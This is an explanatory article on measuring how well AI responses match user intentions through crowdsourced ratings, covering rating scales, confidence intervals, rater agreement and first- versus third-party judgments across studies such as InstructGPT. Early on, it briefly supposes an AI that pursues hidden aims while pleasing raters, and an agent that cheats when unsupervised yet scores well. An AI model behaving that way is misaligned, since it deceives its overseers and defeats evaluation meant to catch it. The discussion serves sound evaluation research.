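# Crowdsourced ratings of how well AI responses match a user's intention: scales, confidence intervals and rater agreement

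## What is rated and how a rating study runs

Crowdsourced rating is a common way to measure intent alignment, the degree to which an AI model's response does what the user who wrote the prompt meant it to do. Researchers collect prompts, have the model respond to each one, and pay people online to read each prompt and response and score how well they match on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. They then report the average score with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. They also report how closely different raters' scores agreed.

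*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the kind of request users send: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." Suppose a model responds with five ideas for new careers. The list may be fluent, accurate and exactly five items long, but it still misses what the user probably wanted. A rater (the person who scores responses) might give it a 2 out of 5. Another rater might reason that someone bored with a career could benefit from ideas for a different one, and give it a 4.

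### The broad sense and the narrow one

The term also has a broader use in AI safety. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) counts an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property "intent alignment". It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to the store to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned under this definition because it is trying to get H whatever H wants, even though it is wrong about H's preference. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading of "do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to aim at what H does want, the oranges. Christiano thinks the *de re* reading is defensible but likes it less because it brings in many problems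 that seem less urgent.

A rater in the same story sees a bag of apples and gives it a low score, so a system can be aligned in Christiano's sense and do badly in a rating study. A system with quite different aims might get excellent scores by giving users exactly what they ask for, because doing so serves those aims for the time being. Raters see only the output, not the aims behind it. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system at all. One cannot simply infer the motive from the training objective, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and it would still be wrong to say that humans have an incentive to maximize it.

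In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) instead define alignment by behaviour. They look for a policy that makes an agent "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. This definition is closer to something a rater could check, because behaviour is visible, but a policy covers every situation the agent might meet, including those that nobody watches. Leike and colleagues list, as one possible failure, an agent that has an incentive to find shortcuts and cheat when it is unsupervised. Such an agent could earn top marks in a rating study, because somebody reads every response that is rated.

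Raters score how well one response fits one user's intention. A high average over many scores is decent evidence of how the model behaves on prompts like those in the sample, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

The method also relies on an assumption stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Someone who could not write a good short story can usually tell whether a story contains the bear, the beach and the seal that the user asked for. The assumption fails for a question answered with only yes or no, because the rater has to work out the answer before judging it. Leike and colleagues think it holds again if the user also wants an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce.

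### From prompts to an average

Researchers begin a study by sampling prompts from the logs of a real service or by asking people to write some. The average rating at the end describes the model's performance only on that mixture of requests. The model generates a response to each prompt, and the prompt and response together form a rated response, the unit that receives ratings. If the study includes several models, each responds to the same prompts, and the researchers shuffle the order in which raters see the results.

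Next the researchers write the question. In its plainest form it asks how well the response does what the user meant, with options from 1 to 5. Those options form an ordinal scale: their order is known, but nobody knows whether the distances between them are equal. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, yet the step from 2 to 3 may stand for a much larger improvement than the step from 3 to 4. (Taking a mean treats the steps as equal, a problem for later.)

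A single question with ordered options is a Likert-type question, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert. A Likert scale proper adds up the answers to several such questions about the same thing, so that quirks in the wording of any one matter less. Papers on AI rarely make this distinction, and nearly every "Likert score" in them is the answer to one question. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had raters judge machine-written summaries for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on what they call a "7-point Likert scale". Strictly, these were four Likert-type questions, each with its own result.

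In pointwise rating, a rater scores one response by itself. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Pointwise rating shows how good a rater thinks each response is, which pairwise comparison doesn't, but it leaves each rater to decide what a 4 means. Many studies collect both.

Researchers recruit and pay raters through a crowd platform, an online marketplace such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. They post the task with its pay, and workers who meet the stated conditions take it up, often for a few minutes and without communicating with the researchers. Several raters should score each response, because one person can misread a prompt or click carelessly, and because researchers can't tell from a single rating whether others would have agreed. Every extra rating costs money that could have bought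 a rating of a new response, so collecting three ratings per response is a compromise.

The ratings below are invented, and there are few enough to work through by hand. Three raters each scored the same eight responses from 1 (does not do what the user meant) to 5 (does exactly what the user meant).

| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
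| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Mean | 3.63 | 4.13 | 3.75 | 3.83 |

The 24 ratings sum to 92, so their mean is 3.83. Averaging the eight response means gives the same figure because every response has the same number of ratings. With unequal numbers, the two calculations could give different results, and the researchers would have to choose between them. Six responses average 3.67 or more and two average 2.33 or less, so the overall mean combines mostly good responses with two failures. Rater B's scores average half a point higher than rater A's. All three raters agreed only on response 8, and each gave response 5 a different score.

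Besides the mean, a study can report the share of ratings that reach the top score. Stiennon and colleagues also reported how often a summary received the full 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Summaries from their best 2020 model did so 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the summaries written by people. In the invented table, the corresponding share is 9 of 24 ratings, or 37.5 percent.

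A confidence interval and a measure of agreement accompany the mean. The confidence interval shows how much the mean of 3.83 might change if the researchers repeated the study. Its width depends on whether they treat the 24 ratings as independent, but the ratings are not independent because some share a response or a rater. The measure of agreement shows how closely the three columns of ratings match across the eight responses.

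### The InstructGPT study

The best-known early example is OpenAI's 2022 evaluation of InstructGPT. The models are now outdated, but the study illustrates many of the choices involved in rating studies, as well as a few gaps in reporting. GPT-3, released in 2020, predicted the next word of a text, and users had to coax it into doing what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned it on human feedback to produce InstructGPT. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and the language model then trained to score well with the second model. The researchers needed to know whether InstructGPT followed its users' intentions better than GPT-3 did.

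The prompts came mainly from customers who had typed them into a test page for OpenAI's models. The test set used for the evaluation had 3,196 prompts, about 1.8 per customer, all from customers with no prompts in the training data. Over 96 percent of the whole dataset was in English. Nearly half of the customer prompts sorted by type were requests to generate text. Open questions and brainstorming were the next most common types, but were much less frequent.

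Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data labeling. They screened candidates for agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank several outputs, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent agreement. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7 with a soft cutoff at 6, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. Those selected received training and detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Many did the work full-time. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and Filipino and Bangladeshi were the most common nationalities. Most respondents thought the pay was fair, but the researchers did not publish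 the hourly wage.

The contractors had to do their best to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They marked the intent as unclear on 7.9 percent of test prompts. Under the written instructions, a helpful output should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task", which includes "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." These criteria describe intent alignment in the narrow sense. But for the final evaluation, contractors also had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks, whereas the instructions for collecting training data had put helpfulness first.

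A contractor saw the prompt beside one output and rated the output's overall quality from 1 to 7. Below that was a list of yes/no questions. One asked whether the output "Fails to follow the correct instruction / task", and others covered sexual or violent content, harmful advice and whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant. After rating each output by itself, the contractor ranked all the outputs for that prompt and could give outputs of similar quality the same rank. The interface labeled only the ends of the quality scale, with "1 = worst, 7 = best". This was a choice, since the same team also described the middle of a seven-point scale in a separate test of how well models continued a given text.

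The 1–7 score in this study therefore measures more than intent alignment, because raters were supposed to deduct points for a false claim even when the response did exactly what the user meant. The yes/no question about following the correct instruction is a closer measure of intent alignment, but it cannot separate a response that barely does the job from one that does it perfectly.

Ouyang and colleagues used preferences as their main result and the 1–7 scores as supporting evidence. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 ± 3 percent of the time. The figure was 71 ± 4 percent when GPT-3's prompt began with carefully chosen examples. Contractors also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. The 1–7 scores largely followed the same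 pattern, and InstructGPT followed the correct instruction more often.

A weakness of these comparisons is that the contractors who judged InstructGPT had also supplied its training data. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), because it can show that a model has learned to please a particular group of people without showing that their judgments capture what matters. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group, the held-out labelers, who produced no training data. They came from the same two suppliers but took no screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This result answers the concern that the model had merely fitted its trainers' habits. It does less to show that the labelers' judgments capture what matters to users, since both groups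 came from the same labor market, worked from OpenAI's instructions, and were not a representative sample of users. In OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike concede that the procedure does not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

Ouyang and colleagues state in a figure caption that error bars throughout the paper are 95 percent confidence intervals, but they do not explain the calculation in their account of the evaluation or in the appendix on human data. If they used the textbook formula for a percentage, intervals of ±3 at 85 percent and ±4 at 71 percent would each correspond to roughly 500 independent comparisons. It is unclear whether they allowed for the same 40 people making all these judgments, which affects how far the width of the intervals can be trusted. The usual advice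 is to collect several ratings per response, but because of cost they collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. The averages therefore smooth out differences between prompts but do not correct any one person's misreading.

The agreement figures are even harder to interpret, because Ouyang and colleagues do not define agreement. Contractors who supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time, and held-out labelers, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high" and compare them with the 73 ± 4 percent agreement among researchers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues, where two people agreed if they preferred the same summary in a pair. The InstructGPT figures are therefore most likely about preferences too, and two people choosing at random from a pair would agree half the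 time. Chance agreement is lower when there are more options. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other only about 60 percent of the time, but random choices would have matched 25 percent of the time. The ties that OpenAI allowed in 2022 make the rates harder still to compare with chance, since cases where one labeler chose a tie and the other a preference could be counted as disagreements or left out.

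The margins of error are not directly comparable either, because Stiennon and colleagues use error bars of one standard error. Their ±4 would be about ±8 as a 95 percent interval. None of these percentages measures how often two contractors gave the same response the same score from 1 to 7. Citing the 73 percent in support of a pointwise rating study means using a figure from a different task.

The contractors did not write the prompts they judged, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who had only the prompt to read may have inferred a different intention from the user's.

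## Whose intention the rater judges

A contractor who rates a response to somebody else's prompt does two jobs. The contractor first works out what the user wanted, then scores the response against that reconstruction, and can go wrong at either step. Let *u* be the score that the user would have given, *m* the shift caused by misreading the intention, and *j* the shift caused by misjudging the response. A third-party rating, meaning one from somebody other than the writer of the prompt, is then

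*s* = *u* + *m* + *j*

The two errors may cancel in a single rating. But if they are unrelated, their variances add, so third-party scores vary more widely around the user's than they would from misjudgment alone. In first-party rating, the person who wrote the prompt scores the response, so *m* largely disappears.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose the response describes antioxidants and mental alertness. One rater takes "you" to mean people in general, sees a decent answer to a casual question, and gives it a 5. Another takes "you" to mean the person asking and pictures someone with a reason to ask, such as high blood pressure. This rater gives it a 2 because it never mentions the risk to someone with that condition. Both ratings are sensible, and they differ because the raters interpreted the question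 differently.

Suppose the user does have high blood pressure, but seven of the ten raters picture the casual reader. The mean is (7 × 5 + 3 × 2) / 10 = 4.1, although the user would have given a 2. A hundred raters who split the same way would also average 4.1, with a narrower confidence interval around the wrong number. Averaging reduces errors that differ from rater to rater, but it can't correct a misreading that most raters share.

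Malaviya and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 queries from five datasets for testing language models, to see how much real prompts leave open. Fewer than 2 percent were ambiguous in the strict sense of having several meanings, like "What is a transformer?" About 18 percent lacked essential information ("What is the best team in the league?"), 19 percent called for an opinion, and 76 percent were open-ended. Many queries fell into more than one group. Raters probably have to fill in details that the user left out more often than they mistake the topic altogether, and different raters fill in those details differently.

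### Reading implied intent

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied how prompts are read separately from how responses are scored. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. Someone who answers an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do" has probably declined. Hota and Jokinen wrote 30 prompts, ten for each of three kinds of implied intent. Information-seeking prompts imply that the user wants facts or an explanation. Direction-seeking prompts imply that the user wants guidance, as in "I don't know how to start this assignment". Expressive prompts mainly convey a feeling or an opinion, as in "That was surprisingly fun", and call for acknowledgment more than facts.

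In Experiment 1, 51 raters from Prolific read short definitions of the three classes and put each prompt into one of them. Two raters chosen at random picked the same class 61.2 percent of the time, compared with about a third by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.414. On the median prompt, 71.6 percent of raters chose the most popular class. On the most divisive prompt, only 22 of the 51 raters (43.1 percent) did, so most raters chose a different class.

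Real prompts are probably harder to classify, because Hota and Jokinen wrote theirs to fit the three classes. The classes are also broad, so two raters can agree that a user wants guidance and still disagree about what the guidance should achieve.

In Experiment 2, five language models responded to the prompts under two conditions. In one, the model's instructions included the kind of intent behind the prompt, for instance that the user was expressing feelings and that the response should engage with them. The baseline instructions left this out. The models all date from 2024 or earlier and are now obsolete, but the experiment is still useful evidence about raters. Each of 84 Prolific raters saw 20 responses, one at a time, and scored their relevance and quality from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

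The raters had to imagine they were using the model themselves. The instructions defined relevance by how accurately the response "aligns with the intent of the prompt", which is very close to intent alignment. But the next sentence was "Is the information directly related to the question asked?" That draws raters' attention back to the prompt's literal words, and it makes little sense when the user expresses delight and asks for nothing.

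Responses generated with the intent spelled out scored about 0.27 of a point higher on relevance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.40. The average rating was 4.08. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, with *F*(1, 250) = 16.64 and *p* < 0.001, where *F* compares the difference between conditions with the noise in the data. The 0.27 comes from a coefficient in the paper's appendix, 0.136 in size, which measures the distance from the overall average to either condition and is therefore half the gap between them. The gap for quality was also about 0.27. The best and worst of the five models differed by about 1.1 points on relevance.

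The estimated gain in relevance was 0.36 points for expressive prompts, 0.25 for direction-seeking ones and 0.21 for information-seeking ones. The differences between these gains are easily small enough to be noise, though it would be plausible for expressive prompts to gain most, because a literal reading serves them worst.

Hota and Jokinen also used a mixed-effects model to estimate how much of the variation came from raters and how much from responses. After allowing for the AI model, the condition and the class of prompt, the variance in relevance scores was 0.225 between raters and 0.091 between responses. Raters' average scores had a standard deviation of nearly half a point, more than the effect of spelling out the intent. The remaining variance of 0.538 was specific to individual raters' scores for individual responses. It could reflect a rater's own interpretation of the prompt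 or a careless click, and the experiment can't separate the two.

For Experiment 3, Hota and Jokinen randomly drew ten pairs of responses from the prompts where individual ratings of the two kinds of response had differed by more than 2 points. Twenty-nine new raters chose the response in each pair that they found more relevant and of higher quality. They picked the one generated with the intent spelled out in 196 of 290 choices (67.6 percent). Raters still chose the baseline almost a third of the time, even though the pairs had been selected for large differences. Because of that selection, the percentage is weak evidence about preferences over all 30 prompts.

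The researchers wrote the prompts in these experiments to illustrate their classes, so there was no real user whose intention the raters could judge. The experiments show that raters rate responses higher, at least by a quarter of a point, when they take account of an implied intention. They don't test whether raters can recover a real user's intention, which would require ratings from the users as well.

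### Comparing users with outsiders

*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) is one of the cleanest tests of whether people judge search results differently for their own queries than for other people's. Paid assessors chose queries from their own search histories, then compared two sets of ten results for their own queries and for five belonging to other people. The queries were not labelled by owner. In five of the six experiments, the researchers had made one set worse, for example by moving lower-ranked results up, so they knew which set was better on average.

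Owners favored the better set more strongly than non-owners in all five of these experiments, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. In one experiment, 24 owners were enough to establish which set was better, compared with 43 non-owners. In another, each group needed 60. The benefit of owning the query varied widely depending on what was wrong with the results.

Most chatbot responses have no such known answer, so later studies treat the user's own rating as the standard. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, recruited 51 users who brought their own questions to what was meant to resemble an automated search assistant. The responses came from 25 people who looked things up. Users graded their satisfaction from 0 to 4 after each conversation. Three outside raters per conversation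 later read the transcript and tried to grade it from the user's point of view.

When all three outsiders gave a conversation the same grade, the user had also given it that grade 62 percent of the time. The figure rises to 91 percent if "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" count as one grade, so the mismatch was largely between those two top grades. When the outsiders split two to one, the user's grade matched the majority's 48 percent of the time and the third outsider's 37 percent of the time.

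Chu and colleagues then tried to improve the outsiders' grades. Raters reconsidered their grades after learning that they disagreed, and again after seeing the others' grades. Agreement among raters rose from a Fleiss' kappa of −0.13 to 0.40. But the exact match between their median grade and the user's rose only from 33 to 36 percent for conversations, and from 39 to 42 percent for single turns. These low figures seem to cover only the cases on which raters initially disagreed, since the match over all conversations must have been higher. Finally, the raters met to discuss the conversations on which they still disagreed. Kappa reached 0.96, but their grades still matched the users' in fewer than 40 percent of conversations.

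Close agreement among third-party raters is thus weak evidence that they have understood the user. The raters in this study had learned to agree on a grade that the user often didn't share. Chu and colleagues looked for reasons in 33 conversations where users and raters were at least two grades apart. The users' most common complaint, in eight conversations, was that responses were too short to be useful. Three users found them too long, and two were annoyed by slow replies, which a rater reading the transcript afterward doesn't experience. Satisfaction is broader than intent alignment, so part of the gap doesn't come from misreading what users wanted.

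Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, found a similar gap for social chatbots. Crowd workers held 1,920 conversations with four chatbots and rated their own conversations. Three new raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk then scored each conversation from the transcript. Across conversations, the correlation between first-party and third-party scores was 0.32. The third-party raters also hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0 again means chance agreement, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating.

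First-party and third-party ratings agreed more closely when Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the scores for each chatbot, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of averages. A correlation this high is easier to reach with only a handful of averages, and the correlation between their rank orders was 0.61, which wasn't statistically significant. Still, outsiders may be able to tell a much better system from a much worse one even when they are poor judges of single conversations. They did miss finer differences, since first-party ratings depended on whether the conversation was about a positive or a negative emotion, while third-party ratings showed no significant effect. The "users" were also role-playing situations that the researchers had assigned, so even the first-party scores don't come from people with a need of their own.

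*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for someone, makes the same comparison with a simulated user, a language model that knows the user's full need. Two human raters saw the conversation and the result but not the hidden task. Their ratings agreed more with those of an automated judge that also looked on from outside (kappa 0.52 and 0.60) than with those of the simulated user (0.37 and 0.44 when the agent delivered its result). Yet the simulated user's ratings separated successful results from failures better.

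Reading a stranger's state of mind from text can be harder still. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions they had expressed, or "neutral". Six other people labeled each post. The kappa agreement between the majority of these readers and the writer ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than readers who differed on at least two of these. A request should be easier to interpret than an emotion, because its writer is trying to make the reader understand what to do. The result is most relevant to expressive prompts, where the user may not be requesting anything.

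### Letting users rate their own results

The most direct remedy is to recruit people who have something they want done, let them use the system, and have them rate what they get. Two studies from 2026 did this with images. *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that turns a short brief and some reference images into an editable diagram of what the AI takes the user to want, then generates a design from it. People recruited through Prolific each came up with three ideas, such as a book cover about a magician. They wrote the brief, uploaded four to six images, and listed at least four key features the design should have. The researchers withheld this list from the generator and kept it for the evaluation.

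Each participant then rated two designs for every idea, without knowing how either was made. On a 5-point scale of how well the design matched the idea, ToMigo's designs averaged 3.98 and designs generated without the diagram averaged 4.02. With 280 ideas, Hegemann and colleagues could conclude that the two were equivalent to within 0.15 of a point. The diagram did not improve the first designs, though it was also meant to help users revise them later.

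Hegemann and colleagues compared the feature lists with the briefs and found that 49 percent of the features were stated explicitly and 35 percent were implied. The other 16 percent were unrelated to the brief, only weakly implied by it, or in conflict with it, so a third-party rater who had only the brief could hardly have checked for them.

Lists like these also record the intention before the user sees any result. Without a list, a user who likes an unexpected blue background may come to believe they wanted blue from the start. But writing the list takes effort, and it may leave out wishes that the user notices only when a design violates them. Participants in the ToMigo study spent about 80 minutes on three ideas and earned £12 each, while a third-party rater can score a short response in a minute or two.

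*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that asks questions before it generates an image. A user who types "an app icon for hiking" chooses between pictures of a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail, and the system builds a fuller prompt from such choices. The researchers assigned each of 128 Prolific users to either this method or ordinary prompting, and each user worked on their own idea for up to 15 minutes. The sum of four alignment scores, each from 1 to 7, averaged 21.84 with the questions and 18.23 without them. Wen and colleagues describe this as a 19.8 percent improvement, which is about 0.9 of a point per score.

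These scores measure more than whether one image matches one intention. Wen and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire because, they note, no standardized measure of alignment with user intentions exists for open-ended tasks. Its items also covered how capable users felt of getting what they wanted and how well the system helped them communicate and clarify it. A method that asks helpful questions might score well on those items without producing a better final image. The method's questions may also change what users want. Someone who had no particular picture in mind may choose the mountain after seeing it among the options, and an image of a mountain will then match. This could help the user, but it makes the intention partly a product of the system being tested.

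### What first-party ratings lose

Users know what they meant, but they can't always judge whether they got it, because they often ask about things they don't know. A user who asks whether two medicines are safe together may give a 5 to a response that confidently and wrongly says they are, because it is clear and seems to settle the matter. The user wanted the truth, so a pharmacist would give the same response a 1. For prompts like this, researchers need an expert to check the facts, whoever judges how well the response matches the user's intention.

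Relying on users also makes it hard to get a representative sample, because most customers ignore a service's invitation to leave a rating. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), only 537 of 8,880 customer chats, about 6 percent, ended with a rating. A language model that read the transcripts estimated average satisfaction at 2.91 for customers who had left no rating and 3.62 for those who had. Its estimates correlated at only about 0.65 with the ratings customers left, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but an average of volunteered ratings could well be too high.

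Recruiting users for a study reduces this problem but creates others. Chouldechova and Mease found that the queries their assessors volunteered had about half as many spelling errors as ordinary Google queries. They could use only 39 to 55 percent of the queries in each experiment because many assessors never completed their tasks. In a longer study, when a query's owner drops out, no one else can rate that query as a first party.

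Each response has only one possible first-party rater, so researchers can't calculate inter-rater agreement. They could ask the same user to rate the response again a week later, but that would measure the user's consistency. They also can't average out a user's mistake, or tell whether a high score comes from a good response or a lenient user. In the small table of invented ratings, rater B was half a point more generous than rater A. If eight different users had each rated the response to their own prompt, the table would have a single column of scores, and generosity like rater B's would look like better performance by the model.

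### Telling outsiders what the user wanted

Several third-party raters can judge the same response if they are shown a statement of the user's intention. Malaviya and colleagues tested a version of this by attaching questions and answers to vague queries. For the coffee question, the added context could be that the user has hypertension. Three Prolific raters compared two responses to each query, either with or without the context, and the researchers measured how often raters chose the majority's option. Without context, they did so 66 to 71 percent of the time across the three pairs of models. The rate was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher with context, but the increase was statistically significant for only one pair, and only when the models had also received the context.

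The context also changed which model won. Raters who saw no context preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 to 40 percent, with the rest ties. When both the models and the raters had the context, GPT-4o won by 53 to 33 percent. This reversal came from giving the context to the models as well as the raters. When only the raters had it, Gemini still won by 51 to 41 percent, and the human raters' preferred model didn't change for the other two pairs either. These models are from 2024, so the ranking itself is of historical interest.

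The context gave all the raters the same target, but language models had written it, and no user had held that intention. An invented purpose can make raters agree more without bringing their ratings any closer to what real users want. A statement from the actual user avoids this problem, but someone has to collect it, and it will still be incomplete if users write briefs like those in the ToMigo study. Raters may also treat a detailed statement as a checklist and give high marks to a response that meets every condition but would disappoint the user.

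A cheaper option is to let raters say that they cannot tell what the user wanted. OpenAI's contractors had this option in the InstructGPT study, and Li and colleagues let readers call an emotion "unrecognizable". Raters then don't have to guess, but the average leaves out the prompts they found unclear. Suppose that 92 responses out of 100 average 4.2, and that the users behind the 8 unclear prompts would have given their responses 2.5. The average for all 100 would be 4.06. Researchers who offer the option should therefore report how often raters used it. The option also doesn't help when raters misread a prompt without realizing it. The rater who took the coffee question for idle curiosity had no doubt about its meaning, and would still have given the response a 5.

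## The question put to raters and the labels on the scale

Raters who understand a prompt the same way can still give the response different scores, because they also have to turn their judgment into a number. Two raters might agree that the list of new careers misses what the bored employee wanted but could be of some use, yet one gives it a 2 and the other a 3. Researchers can reduce this disagreement through the wording of the question and anchors, the words or examples that define points on the scale.

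### Kinds of anchor

If a scale has only numbers and raters get no further instructions, they have to guess which end is good, so researchers usually label at least the two ends, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But a label like "worst" could mean the worst response imaginable or the worst one in the batch, and a rater who has just read twenty good responses might give a slightly disappointing one the lowest rating. The meaning of a label such as "does nothing the user wanted" depends less on what else the rater has seen.

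When only the ends of a scale are labeled, raters choose their own meanings for the points in between. Survey methodologists generally recommend labeling every point, because people tend to answer more consistently when they don't have to invent those meanings. The labels also affect what an average means. A mean of 3 is favorable on a scale of "poor, fair, good, very good, excellent", but neutral on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good" with "neither good nor bad" in the middle. Raters in two studies that both report a mean of 3.8 out of 5 may therefore have had quite different opinions of the responses.

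One-word labels such as "fair" leave each rater to decide how much a response can get wrong and still earn that label. A more detailed label describes what a response at that point on the scale does, for example "completes part of the task but leaves out something the user needs". Raters then choose the description that fits best, which works well unless a response fits none of the descriptions or two of them.

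Worked examples can settle cases like these. Researchers show raters a prompt, a response and the score it should get, preferably with the reason. But raters may generalize from the wrong feature of an example. If the only example of a 5 is also the longest response, some will conclude that long responses deserve a 5.

### Agreeing with a statement or answering a question

Researchers can ask raters how much they agree with a statement, such as "The response does what the user meant", or ask directly, "How well does the response do what the user meant?" Agreement scales are convenient because the same options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", fit any statement. A direct question needs options that suit it, such as "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "very well" and "completely".

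Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, a habit called acquiescence. Let *a* be the share of ratings from people who choose "agree", a 4, without regard to the response, and let *μ* be the mean of all the other ratings. The study then finds a mean of

(1 − *a*)*μ* + 4*a*

If *a* is 0.15, a poor model whose mean should be 2.0 gets 2.30, and a good model whose mean should be 4.2 gets 4.17. The gap between them shrinks by 15 percent, from 2.2 to 1.87, and collecting more ratings doesn't restore it.

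A traditional remedy is to give half the raters the opposite statement, "The response fails to do what the user meant", and reverse their scores. An automatic 4 then becomes a 2, so the automatic ratings average 3 across the two halves. This removes the upward bias, but the two models would then score 2.15 and 4.02, still 1.87 apart. Negative statements also cause mistakes, because raters have to disagree with them to praise a response.

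Agreement is also an awkward measure of how well a response matches what the user meant. A rater who thinks a response is perfect could reasonably disagree with "The response does most of what the user meant", because it does all of it. Another rater might choose "strongly agree" because they are certain that the response is adequate. Survey methodologists usually prefer to ask directly how well the response matches, with options that name the degree, because this avoids both problems. A careless rater can still click the same option every time.

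### Three published scales

Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, compared short prompts with longer ones that also specified details such as audience, purpose and format. Peng wrote a five-point scale of "goal alignment" for a language model judge, but human raters could use the same anchors.

Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2025), the manual for contractors who judge search results, has a comparable scale called Needs Met. The September 2025 edition was still current as of October 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026). Google put the number of contractors at about 16,000 in 2023.

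| Point | Goal alignment | Needs Met |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Audience, purpose, depth and format all match, and the user can use the output at once | Fully Meets: the one specific result that a query with a clear intent is looking for |
| Second | Achieves the main goals, with minor gaps in depth or specificity | Highly Meets: very helpful for any dominant, common or reasonable minor intent |
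| Middle | Completes the task but in the wrong direction | Moderately Meets: helpful for any such intent |
| Fourth | Generic, so the user needs three or more follow-up prompts | Slightly Meets: less helpful for such an intent, or helpful for an unlikely one |
| Lowest | Irrelevant, or misses the purpose completely | Fails to Meet: fails all or almost all users |

The middle point of Peng's scale has a clear example, in which a user needs a framework for making decisions and gets a literary essay. The labels are less helpful when the response suits the audience but has the wrong format, or when the user would need one or two follow-up prompts. They also don't mention truth, so a false report for the right audience could get a 5 unless the rater decides that false information isn't usable. The largest gap is in how to determine the user's intention. For short prompts, Peng told the judge to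 infer what the user most likely wanted, and a human rater would have to do the same.

The choice of question changed which prompts scored higher. When the judge scored overall quality, responses to the short prompts averaged 4.90 and responses to the detailed prompts 4.53. For goal alignment, responses to the detailed prompts averaged higher, at 4.61 against 4.34. One short prompt produced an essay on law and morality that scored 4 for quality but only 2 for goal alignment, because the user needed practical guidance.

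The result for goal alignment doesn't prove that the detailed prompts served users better, because Peng had no independent statement of what each user wanted. Peng acknowledges that the detailed prompts may have scored better partly because they specified more. The judge also gave responses from its own model averages between 4.92 and 5.00 on goal alignment, so detailed anchors didn't prevent near-perfect scores. On a separate question about obeying the prompt's constraints, all 180 responses to the short prompts scored exactly 5 because those prompts contained no constraints to break. A "does not apply" option would have kept these scores out of the average.

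Google's raters judge how well a result serves the range of people who might type a query. Someone in Austin, Texas, who searches for "verbena" may want the plant or a local restaurant, and a good page about the restaurant is rated Highly Meets. Raters don't have to guess which user typed the query, but their ratings don't measure whether a particular user got what they meant.

Needs Met also combines how likely an interpretation is with how well the result serves it. For the query "hot dog", a good page about an obscure 1984 film of that name gets Slightly Meets, and a mediocre page of recipes could get the same rating. In a study of AI responses, developers would want to distinguish these cases, because the first would be a misread intention and the second a poor attempt at the right task.

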